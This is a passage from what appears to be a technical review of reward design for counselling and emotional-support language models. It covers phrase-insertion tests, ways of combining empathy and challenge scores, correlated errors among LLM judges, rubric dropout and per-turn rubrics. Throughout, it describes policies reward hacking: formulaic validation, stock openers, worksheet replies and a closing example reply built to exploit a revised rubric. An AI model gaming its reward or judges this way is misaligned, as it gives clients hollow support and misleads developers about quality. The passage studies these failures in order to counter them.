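Another version rewarded using many tactics within one reply, and the models' replies came to include almost nine of the ten tactics. The judge's rating for shifting attention to the supporter rose from about 1.1 to 3.6 in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger, probably because sharing personal experiences is one of the ten. Overall empathy fell below the untrained level, although only the larger model's drop was statistically reliable. Here the same models with the same clients do show gaming, because the rewarded variety of tactics nearly doubled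 while the independent empathy score fell.

A person wrote every earlier reply in the test conversations, and in the published examples, the stickiness score compares the model's tactics with those in that person's last reply. So none of these figures measures how often a model would repeat itself in a session where it wrote every reply.

### Adding and removing a phrase

Counts show that a habit spread during training, but not that the scorer paid for it. A phrase insertion test checks the scorer directly. The developer scores a set of replies, adds the phrase to each, scores them again and averages the change:

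δ = average of [r(x, y with the phrase) − r(x, y)]

Here x is the conversation, y is the reply and r is the score. Any extra sentence might raise the score, so the test needs comparison sentences. The figures below are invented and apply to replies to the client with the review.

| Sentence added | Change in score |
|---|---|
| "That sounds really hard, and your feelings are completely valid." | +0.5 |
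| "Stumbling in front of the person who is judging your work feels rotten." | +0.3 |
| "I have read your message and will now reply to it." | +0.1 |

With this scorer, length would raise the score a little, acknowledgement would raise it more, and acknowledgement that could apply to any client would raise it most. The developer could then add the stock sentence to replies to a client who has just announced a promotion. If the score still rises by 0.5, the increase doesn't depend on what the client said.

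A good reply often should acknowledge distress, so a positive result doesn't prove a fault. Showing that the policy learned the phrase from the reward also requires the counts from before and after training. If the phrases with the highest δ are also the ones whose odds rose most, the reward is the likely cause of the increase.

Inserting a phrase can also create text that no policy would write. A second acknowledgement makes a reply clumsy, and that clumsiness may lower the score. Deleting the phrase from the trained policy's own replies avoids this problem, unless the next sentence depends on the phrase. Phrases can also interact, so one that doesn't raise the score alone may still raise it before a question.

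None of the counselling runs described so far reports such a test on its scorer. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers in a similar design for general chat. In counselling, Pombal and colleagues came closest when they told the models to keep each reply under four sentences. Average MindEval scores rose, though the best models' scores fell. The average rise suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour length. But telling a model to be brief also changes what it writes, so the result can't isolate the effect of length as deleting a sentence would.

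### How MindEval works and how far it agrees with psychologists

MindEval has the advantage of testing whole conversations. A program first samples a patient's attributes, such as job, sleep and severity of symptoms, and a language model turns them into a life story for the simulated patient. The counselling model receives some basic facts about the patient but not the scoring guidelines.

The guidelines cover unexamined beliefs directly. A counsellor who validates "without any therapeutic direction" should score 1 to 2, the lowest band, on clinical accuracy. A counsellor who offers "Thanks for sharing" and doesn't follow it up should score in the same band on AI-specific communication. The judge is also instructed that most AI conversations should score between 2 and 4, which may make real differences look smaller.

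To validate the judge, four psychologists rated 60 conversations, in which three models each counselled the same 20 simulated patients. When two models counselled the same patient, the judge preferred the one with the higher average rating from the psychologists 67% of the time. Each psychologist agreed with the average of the other three 59–68% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. Pombal and colleagues call the judge's agreement strong, and it is as good as a psychologist's, but neither is precise. Averaging over 50 patients removes much of the random error. But the validation compared three different models, and two checkpoints of one policy may be harder to tell apart.

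The choice of simulated patient also affects the scores. When Pombal and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5 as the patient, 86% of model pairs kept the same order. But GPT-5's score as a counsellor fell from 3.60 to 3.33, and Gemma3 4B's rose from 3.05 to 3.41. These shifts are about as large as the total decline in the run by Baldo and colleagues, so a developer can compare checkpoints reliably only if the same model plays the patient for all of them.

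MindEval tested the realism of its simulated patients by comparing their messages with those of ten psychologists who played patients from the same profiles. The psychologists' messages included more moments of reluctance, but even these were role-played. MindEval also excludes imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations, so it can't detect whether a policy gets worse at handling them.

### Judges from other model families

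If a policy has learned to exploit one judge, a judge from another company's model may not share the weakness. BN and colleagues used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their results show that adding judges in this way has limits as a safeguard. The three gave the same verdict on acknowledgement in 99% of cases, but on therapeutic appropriateness in only 53%. The average appropriateness score was 0.52 from Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.90 from GPT-5.4. BN and colleagues conclude that Opus recognized the rules of exposure therapy while GPT-5.4 rewarded warmth.

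Judges therefore agree most readily on the quality that is easiest to fake. Their agreement was no better than chance on false reassurance, which matters most for a client whose belief goes unexamined.

Using the same judge to grade a model before and after training cancels out the judge's general leniency, but not its blind spots. If a judge gives nearly every warm reply full marks, its scores can't show a decline. Judges can also favour their own replies. When GPT-5 was MindEval's judge, it rose by an average of 1.6 places in the rankings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly when it judged itself.

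### Blinded clinicians

Clinicians can recognize problems that all the automated judges miss, provided they don't know which version of the model wrote a reply. One peer counsellor in the Brown study said that phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that" work for a therapist but feel wrong from an AI. Knowing that a reply comes from the trained version may similarly influence a clinician's rating. TherapyGym's clinicians rated replies blind, but on the same scale as the reward.

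Hiding the labels may not be enough, because replies were almost three times as long after the PsychoCounsel training and a rater would soon guess which version was which. Developers could shorten the long replies, but that would remove some of the habits they want to study. They can at least ask raters to guess which version wrote each reply, then check whether those who guessed correctly gave different marks.

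Clinicians also disagree most about some of the qualities that matter here. Three experts had rated the conversations that Zhan and colleagues used for testing. Their pairwise agreement, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.62 and 0.73 on whether a supporter encouraged elaboration, but as low as 0.25 on validating emotions. A narrower criterion may work better, such as whether the reply includes a question whose answer could confirm or weaken the client's belief about her boss.

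To catch openings that recur across clients, clinicians could compare ten replies from each version, each to a different client, and judge which set seems more tailored to the individual clients.

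## Rewarding several qualities at once

Empathy and CBT scores each leave out something the other can cover, so developers can train a policy on both. Neither warmth nor questioning then earns full reward alone. How well this works depends on the rule that combines the scores and on whether the scorers make the same mistakes.

Most counselling rewards with several parts add those parts together. Examples are the rewards for PARTNER, Empathy-R1 (Yao and colleagues) and Echo-N1 (Zhang and colleagues).

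### Four ways to combine two scores

A weighted sum of an empathy score E and a challenge score C is

R = w · E + (1 − w) · C

where w is the weight on empathy. Challenge here means how far a reply leads the client to examine her belief that her boss thinks she's useless. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1, and w is 0.7. The constraint in the last column rejects any reply that scores below 0.5 for challenge and ranks the rest by empathy.

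| Reply | Empathy | Challenge | Weighted sum | Minimum | Product | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock: "That sounds really hard, and your feelings are completely valid." | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Rejected |
| Specific: "Stumbling in front of the person who is judging your work feels rotten. What did your boss say or do after that answer?" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
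| Blunt: "What makes you so sure your boss thinks that?" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The weighted sum puts the stock reply first because that reply's higher empathy score makes up for its almost complete lack of challenge. This happens whenever the empathy weight w is above two-thirds. With equal weights, the specific reply would win by 0.65 to 0.53. The other three rules all put the specific reply first, but each has a drawback.

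**Taking the minimum** bases the reward only on the reply's weakest quality. If the specific reply's empathy fell from 0.70 to 0.60, its reward would stay at 0.60, so the reward gives the model no incentive to keep the reply warmer. One judge's mistaken low score can also determine the whole reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which replacing a sum with a minimum substantially reduced reward hacking, but that study took the minimum over successive steps of reasoning, not over different qualities of one reply.

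If the reward is the product of the scores, a gain in the weaker quality raises it more than an equal gain in the stronger one. For the stock reply, adding 0.05 to the challenge score would raise the product by nearly 0.05, while adding 0.05 to the empathy score would raise it by only 0.005. But multiplying scores requires a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores don't have. A reply that scores −1 and −2 on two such reward models would get a product of +2, so the developer has to rescale the scores first.

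**Constraint.** Developers usually enforce a floor b on challenge with a multiplier μ:

R = E + μ · (C − b)

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that a high multiplier signals a violated constraint and puts more weight on the constrained reward. The constraint therefore works as a weighted sum whose weights change during training, whereas the weight on TherapyGym's safety penalty is fixed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that such methods guarantee the floor only on average, and that enforcing it on every reply makes optimization brittle. If challenge only has to average 0.5, the policy could send the stock reply to 20% of clients and the specific reply to the rest. Challenge would then average exactly 0.50 and empathy 0.75, higher than the 0.70 for empathy if the policy asked everyone a good question.

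No rule for combining scores can correct errors in the scores themselves. Suppose the policy produces "That sounds really hard, and your feelings are completely valid. What evidence do you have? What would you tell a friend?" and the judges give it 0.90 for empathy and 0.50 for challenge. This reply beats the specific reply on the weighted sum (0.78), the product (0.45) and the constraint (0.90), and loses only on the minimum. It earns its scores with formulaic validation followed by rote questions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

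### When equal weights aren't equal

A developer who gives empathy and challenge equal weight may still get a policy optimized mostly for empathy. Suppose the challenge judge scores the stock, specific and blunt replies 0.50, 0.60 and 0.66, and the empathy scores are the same as before. The stock reply again gets the highest combined score, 0.73 against 0.65 for the next best, because the empathy scores differ much more than the challenge scores.

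*MO-GRPO* (2025) identified this as a weakness of GRPO, whose advantages are weighted towards whichever reward varies most. To correct it, the method rescales each reward by its spread before adding them. For the three replies, that gives totals of −0.24, +0.47 and −0.23, so the specific reply scores highest. But rescaling also magnifies noise. If the small gaps between the challenge scores were due to chance, they would now count as much as real differences in empathy.

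Rescaling rewards also does little when one is far easier to earn than the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (*GDPO*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model learned to be brief first, and its answers became less accurate as it did. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit.

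The team then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. With each reward rescaled separately, accuracy on AIME, a hard competition test, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

In counselling, a developer could reward empathy only when the challenge score reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would cut the stock reply's weighted sum from 0.70 to 0.03. The method looks promising because warm phrases are probably easier to learn than good questions. But an LLM judge would have to decide whether a question challenged the belief, and the policy could learn to satisfy that judge with stock questions. A fixed threshold would also withhold all credit for comforting someone whose father died last week.

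### Why more judges may add little

A developer might instead use separate judges for empathy, warmth and the therapeutic alliance (the working bond between client and counsellor), then average their scores. If only one judge adds 0.3 points for "I hear you", averaging cuts the bonus to 0.1. If all three add 0.3, the bonus stays at 0.3 because the developer has counted the same preference three times.

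Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the error of an average. If J judges estimate the same quality, each with error variance σ², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J]

Averaging the scores of three judges with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a third of a single judge's. If their errors correlate at 0.7, 80% of the variance remains. These figures assume that all three judges score the same quality, so they don't strictly apply to separate scores for empathy, warmth and alliance. But averaging those scores still can't remove a bonus that all three judges give.

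*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some error patterns. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. A counselling developer who trains five reward models from one base model on the same psychologists' labels gets the weaker type of ensemble.

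*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training on a proxy reward carry over to the true reward when the two are close, and shows why averaging reward models from different training runs brings the proxy closer to the true reward. Averaging removes random differences between runs, but it presumably can't remove a preference for stock openers that every run learned from the same labels.

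Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. On a test of preferences between chatbot replies, it was equivalent to 2.0. Errors were almost as correlated between families (0.39) as within them (about 0.44), and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli didn't test empathy judgements, and several of the judges are now dated, so the number of effective votes may not carry over to counselling.

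Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so a developer can't find one by looking for disagreement. If every judge overrates warm replies by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if warm replies really were that much better. Only outside evidence, such as a measured change in the client's belief, can distinguish the two cases.

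In their own experiment, judges picked the best of 32 answers to maths problems. A panel of five overstated quality less than single judges did and picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often. No other rule for combining the panel's scores, including taking the minimum, reliably beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed modest differences between the rules.

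### A five-part reward against generic empathy

Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, claim that combining rewards "explicitly solves" reward hacking, and they name generic empathy and repetitive phrases as examples. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 815 dialogues adapted from the television series *In Treatment*, in which actors play therapists and patients. After fine-tuning, they applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

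r = 1.1 · r_q + 1.2 · r_e + 1.1 · r_r + 0.7 · r_emp + 0.7 · r_s

- Text quality, r_q, penalizes incoherent text and excessive repetition within a reply.
- Emotional alignment, r_e, checks the emotion label that the model attaches to its own reply against the label in the data.
- Relevance, r_r, is the cosine similarity between the reply and the client's message.
- Empathy, r_emp, comes from a classifier that receives only the reply.
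- Sentiment, r_s, rewards a positive tone.

GPT-4o-mini scored 100 samples from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria. METEOR measures how closely a reply's words match the original therapist's, allowing for synonyms.

| Measure | Untrained | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six criteria | 1.06 | 1.66 | 1.72 |
| Relevance | 1.07 | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| Emotional validation | 1.06 | 1.53 | 1.64 |
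| Practical helpfulness | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| METEOR | 0.069 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Correct emotion labels | 67% | 92% | 99% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement in the judge's scores. Reinforcement learning added 0.06 points, with no margin of error reported, and the final average is still close to the bottom of the scale. The 99% for emotion labels is less impressive than it looks because most therapist lines in the data are labelled neutral, and Zhang and Ive acknowledge that the model overfitted to that label.

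These figures don't test the claim. Testing it would require counting generic or repeated phrases before and after training and comparing the policy with one trained on only some of the five terms, neither of which Zhang and Ive report.

Zhang and Ive's examples suggest that the model still gave generic replies. To a client with flashbacks from an accident, it says, "Do you want to talk about it?", which would suit almost anyone. It also sometimes repeats what the client said. When a client doesn't know how to respond to an ex's texts, it may reply, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suspect that they gave relevance too much weight, which is plausible because repeating a message is an easy way to resemble it. The relevance term was meant to prevent generic replies but may have encouraged parroting. The model was GPT-2, which is weak by current standards, so a newer model trained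 on the same reward might behave quite differently.

### Training for empathy and safety together

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the trade-off itself. It compared a model trained on empathy alone with models trained on empathy and safety. All of them started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older open model. That base model wrote five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and GPT-5 ranked the replies while playing patients whose profiles came from a survey of people with recent mental health problems.

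The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without having it generate new ones for a scorer. Their multi-objective version, MODPO, starts from empathy pairs and adjusts each for safety. With equal weights, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(2β · Δ − Δ_safety)

Δ is how far training has shifted the model towards the more empathetic reply and away from the other. Δ_safety is how much higher the more empathetic reply scores than the other on a safety reward model, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start of training, Δ is zero, and the update towards the more empathetic reply is about 2.7 times as strong when that reply scores one point higher on safety as when it scores one point lower.

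GPT-5 compared the models' replies to 600 new posts while playing 50 other patients. Each percentage is a model's average win rate against the six others in the test, which included GPT-4o and untrained Mistral.

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| One loss for both criteria | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
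| Fine-tuning on empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Adding safety to the reward lowered the empathy score by 16 points and raised the safety score by about 15. These scores are relative, so a safety score of 47.8% doesn't mean that half the replies were unsafe. The model trained only on empathy still ranked above untrained Mistral on safety, so the training didn't make it less safe by this measure, but it missed most of the available improvement.

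The safety benefit shrank as Beikzadeh and colleagues added criteria. A model trained with MODPO on empathy and safety beat untrained Mistral on safety in 70% of comparisons and lost in 30%. A second model, also trained on active listening, trust, autonomy and support for self-motivated change, no longer had a statistically significant safety advantage over untrained Mistral. The researchers attribute this to spreading the optimization over more objectives.

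In a blind comparison on 100 posts, six licensed clinicians preferred that second model to untrained Mistral on every criterion. Their agreement with each other was weak, at 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference, where 0 is the level expected by chance. They didn't rate the empathy-only model, so the trade-off in the table depends on the judgments of GPT-5, which also produced the training labels.

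The study can't show whether balanced training reduces formulaic counselling, because it didn't count stock phrases and none of its criteria covers challenging a client's belief. The closest criterion is support for self-motivated change, but a reply could score well on that by encouraging the client with the review to look for another job, without questioning her belief about her boss.

### Who sets the weights

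Developers usually decide for themselves how much weight each quality gets. Zhang and Ive based their weights on preliminary experiments and say they did not tune them systematically. Beikzadeh and colleagues, unusually, asked clients before setting theirs.

Of the 335 people surveyed, 62.7% put empathy first among five qualities. But when the same people rated each quality's importance out of 5, the averages all fell between 4.16 and 4.35. Weights based on the first choices would give empathy close to two-thirds of the total, the point at which the stock reply beats the specific one, while weights based on the ratings would be almost equal. The weights can therefore depend as much on the question's format as on clients' views.

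Clients can also choose only among the qualities the survey lists. The list left out safety, which the team added as a clinical requirement. It also left out being challenged, so the survey can't show how much clients would value a counsellor who questions their beliefs. Some clients might rank being challenged low and still benefit from it, since questions weakened readers' beliefs more than validation did in the experiment with everyday scenarios.

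Clinicians can better judge what treatment requires, but they don't agree on it either, as the low figure for safety indicates. It would be sensible for clinicians to set minimum standards for safety and for examining beliefs, and for clients to decide how much warmth or directness they want once those are met. Beikzadeh and colleagues argue for something similar when they call safety a "hard constraint". But their training method treats safety as a weighted term, so a large enough gain in empathy can still outweigh a loss of safety.

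For the client with the review, a clinician could rule out the stock reply by requiring a challenge score of at least 0.5. The choice between the specific reply and the blunt one would then depend on the client's own preference.

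## Varying the rubric and fitting it to the client

A clinician who requires a minimum level of challenge still has to define what counts as a challenge. A policy can meet a sensible-sounding CBT criterion such as "Identifies the distortion" by writing "This is mind reading" to every client. Some developers try to make such shortcuts less effective by randomly changing which criteria count. Others write new criteria for each message.

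### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each training prompt, preferably with a good reference answer to work from. A judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted fraction that it meets:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a fault 0.9. In another version, the judge received the whole list and gave the reply a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better.

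As with the weighted sum of empathy and challenge, a reply can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out this weakness. In a rubric with one essential criterion and four optional ones, a reply that meets only the four optional criteria scores 0.55, while a reply that meets only the essential one scores 0.45.

The method worked well in medicine and science. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, its score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than that of training on a judge's overall mark. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the generic list missing what a particular prompt requires.

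A fixed list of criteria also makes the reward easier to game. If the same criterion counts for every client at every step, one phrase that satisfies it earns reward everywhere. Writing separate criteria for each prompt limits this, but those criteria stay the same each time the prompt comes up in training.

### What policies exploited in medical and science rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether better judges would solve the problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same replies on the same rubrics, and their grades were used only for evaluation.

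Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated the share of them, by weight, that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. The counselling examples in the table are invented.

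| Judge's mistake | Share | Possible example in counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion with several parts | 36.0% | Credits "acknowledges the shame and asks about the evidence" for the acknowledgement alone |
| Treats something implied as if the reply stated it | 34.6% | Credits "That sounds hard" as recognizing that the stumble hurt |
| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Credits "What would you tell a friend?" as asking what the boss did |

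The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, with almost the same proportion of each kind. A better judge therefore leaves the same kinds of mistakes for a model to exploit, but fewer of them.

A stronger judge also couldn't correct flaws in the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's completeness rose by 1.07 points, while its factual correctness fell by 0.85 and its conciseness by 2.91.

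About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the reply, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance encouraged the policy to add material, though their evidence is correlational. A counselling rubric that gives points for validation, a named distortion, a thought record and homework would have the same imbalance.

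They also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes replies with the rubric in its instructions, and a program then compares how probable the policy finds those replies with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x, rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The closer Δ is to zero, the more similarly the policy writes with and without the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising and so couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Δ could therefore help a counselling developer who can't afford to have clinicians review every checkpoint. But because Δ depends on the rubric, it probably can't reveal that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

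In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into a judge and could reliably reproduce gaming. Their setup would let a developer test a remedy against a known flaw.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the criteria as written but vary which ones count.

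1. At each training step, a program randomly drops a fraction f of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three.
2. The policy writes 16 replies, and the judge marks each on the full rubric in a single call.
3. The reward is the weighted fraction of the kept criteria that the reply meets. All 16 replies share the same kept criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.
4. The next step draws a new selection. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

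On average, dropout only shrinks a reply's lead over its group by a factor of 1 − f, and GRPO's standardization cancels that out. What changes is the noise in the lead:

variance = f(1 − f) · Σₖ wₖ² · δₖ²

δₖ is the reply's lead over the group average on criterion k. Suppose two replies each lead by 4 points in total, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1. With f at 0.5, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first reply and only 1 for the second. Noise slows learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. Since the average incentive doesn't change, dropout should delay a shortcut rather than make it unprofitable.

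The table gives a stronger judge's scores, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on test questions outside its training data. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

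Dropout hardly changed the best scores in medicine, but it reduced the later decline without preventing it. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy's score still fell 16 points from its peak. Without dropout, late replies were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left to define a good answer.

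Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric has both "validates the feeling" and "acknowledges the emotion", dropping each with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. The rest of the time, a stock opener still earns reward. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

None of these experiments involved counselling, and the medical results by category are a little discouraging for it. Dropping half the criteria raised the pass rate for awareness of context from 31.3% to 44.0%, but for communication only from 35.4% to 35.9%. Counselling rubrics may also be too short for heavy dropout. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, while dropping half of TherapyGym's nine would leave four or five. A criterion about suicidal crises should never be dropped, but Yang and colleagues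 mention such exemptions only as an untested extension.

The stronger judge also graded replies against rubrics, so the gains don't show that people would prefer the replies overall. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that remedies applied during training leave the rubric's own defects in place, and proposes repairing the rubric before training.

### CARE writes a rubric for every turn

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes further with CARE, a method that writes a new rubric before each of the policy's replies. CARE divides the reward between cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, the same dimensions as MICA, but changes their weights and criteria as the conversation develops. The team is largely from SenseTime Research and the University of Science and Technology of China.

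The team trained the rubric generator, a Qwen3-8B model, in two stages. They first had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write rubrics for turns in existing supportive conversations, guided by the supporter's reply and its tactics. Two other language models checked the rubrics, and the team trained the generator on the 1,500 that passed.

They then collected 2,800 pairs of replies and had three people choose the better one in each. The generator writes a rubric from the conversation alone, a judge scores both replies on it, and the generator earns

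r_pref = Σ_d w_d · average over criteria of tanh((s⁺ − s⁻) / 0.7)

The weights w_d of the three dimensions sum to 1, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the preferred and rejected replies' scores on a criterion. Because tanh flattens large gaps, the generator gains little extra from an extreme gap on one criterion. If the scores run from 0 to 5, as in the rubrics, a one-point lead earns 0.89 and a two-point lead 0.99. The generator also gets smaller rewards for a valid format and for weights that match the tactics in the preferred reply.

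The generator no longer changes during policy training. It writes one rubric for each client message, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores six candidate replies against that rubric. The team replaced the original rewards in RLVER and MICA with this one. The table shows EMPA scores for Qwen2.5-7B policies.

| Judge | Untrained | RLVER | MICA | RLVER with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
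| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

CARE leads under every judge, but its lead over MICA ranges from 13 to 55 points. The near-perfect 95.8 comes from a judge in the same model family as the training judge, though that can't explain the whole gain, since Gemini's scores show a larger one. A blind comparison of replies by 15 people with backgrounds in psychology provides better evidence. They chose CARE's replies in 51.5% of the cases where they had a preference, against about 24% each for MICA and RLVER.

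On EQ-Bench 3, the policy scored lower on warmth than both older methods under all three judges, but higher on insight and emotional reasoning, so it apparently didn't succeed by sounding warmer. CARE also made reappraisal more common. These results are promising for CBT, but CARE trains emotional support, and none of its tests measures whether a client's belief changed.

The team also removed parts of the method and retrained the policy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged these results on the Sentient Benchmark.

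| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| MICA's reward model | 22.9 |
| Generator without preference training | 28.2 |
| Generated weights, six fixed criteria | 41.6 |
| Generated criteria, equal weights | 64.2 |
| Full CARE | 91.4 |

Fitting the criteria to the client mattered more than fitting the weights. But without preference training, the rubric generator did worse than six fixed criteria, so a developer who only prompts a language model for a new rubric at every turn may be better off with a good fixed rubric.

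### Could the generator be gamed?

The generator was also trained to raise a judge's score, so it could have learned shortcuts. It writes each rubric without seeing the two replies, so it can't describe the winner directly, but it can still favour features that winners tend to share. The preferred replies averaged 76 words and the rejected ones 70, so criteria that reward detail would have earned the generator a reward slightly more often than criteria that reward brevity. This is an inference from the data, and Huang and colleagues don't report testing it.

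On 166 new pairs, the trained generator's rubrics gave the higher score to the reply people preferred in 59.4% of cases, tied in 11.5% and gave the higher score to the rejected reply in 29.1%. Without training, the model's rubrics scored the preferred reply higher in 49.3%. A policy optimized against the trained generator will therefore sometimes receive more reward for the worse reply, which matters most if the errors consistently reward a trait such as elaborate validation.

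The policy can't alter the generator, but it can influence the conversation the generator receives. It might learn to keep clients talking about their feelings if that produces rubrics that are easy to satisfy. On average, affective empathy had the largest weight until about the eighth turn, and training conversations lasted eight turns. If the same pattern held during training, affective empathy had the largest weight for nearly all of each conversation. The paper includes no plot of reward against an independent measure during training and no count of repeated phrases, so it is unclear whether the policy found such shortcuts.

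### Revising the rubric for the client with the review

A fixed CBT rubric might have two equally weighted criteria, "validates the feeling" and "identifies the distortion". The stock reply to the client who stumbled and the specific reply both score 0.5, because each meets only the first criterion. The specific reply asks about the boss's behaviour but doesn't name the distortion, mind reading.

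A reply that follows a CBT worksheet gets full marks: "Your feelings are completely valid. This is mind reading. What evidence do you have? What would you tell a friend? Against: your earlier reviews went well. Balanced thought: one mistake doesn't define me."

A revised rubric could replace the two criteria and add two penalties:

- **+2:** acknowledges how it felt to stumble in front of her boss, without agreeing that he thinks she's useless
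- **+3:** asks what she saw or heard that made her think so
- **−2:** asks more than one question
- **−3:** supplies the evidence or the balanced thought for her

Mahmoud and colleagues' formula gives credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones, then divides by the total weight, which is 10 here. The marks below were assigned by hand.

| Reply | Fixed rubric | Acknowledges the stumble | Asks what she observed | Several questions | Fills in the record | Revised rubric |
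|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0.5 | No | No | No | No | 0.5 |
| Specific | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1.0 |
| Worksheet | 1.0 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.0 |

The stock reply gets half marks just for avoiding the two faults. This does no harm in GRPO, which depends on the differences between replies' scores. Another common formula subtracts penalties and raises any negative total to zero. It would give both the stock and worksheet replies 0, so the policy wouldn't learn that the worksheet reply is worse.

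The criteria would have to change for another client. For the person whose father died last week, asking for evidence should earn no reward, and a turn-specific rubric can leave that criterion out.

### A new way to game it

A policy trained on the revised rubric might arrive at this reply:

"Stumbling in front of your boss feels rotten. I'm curious what he said after that answer, how he looked, and how your earlier reviews went. Many people in your place find that one weak answer changed very little."

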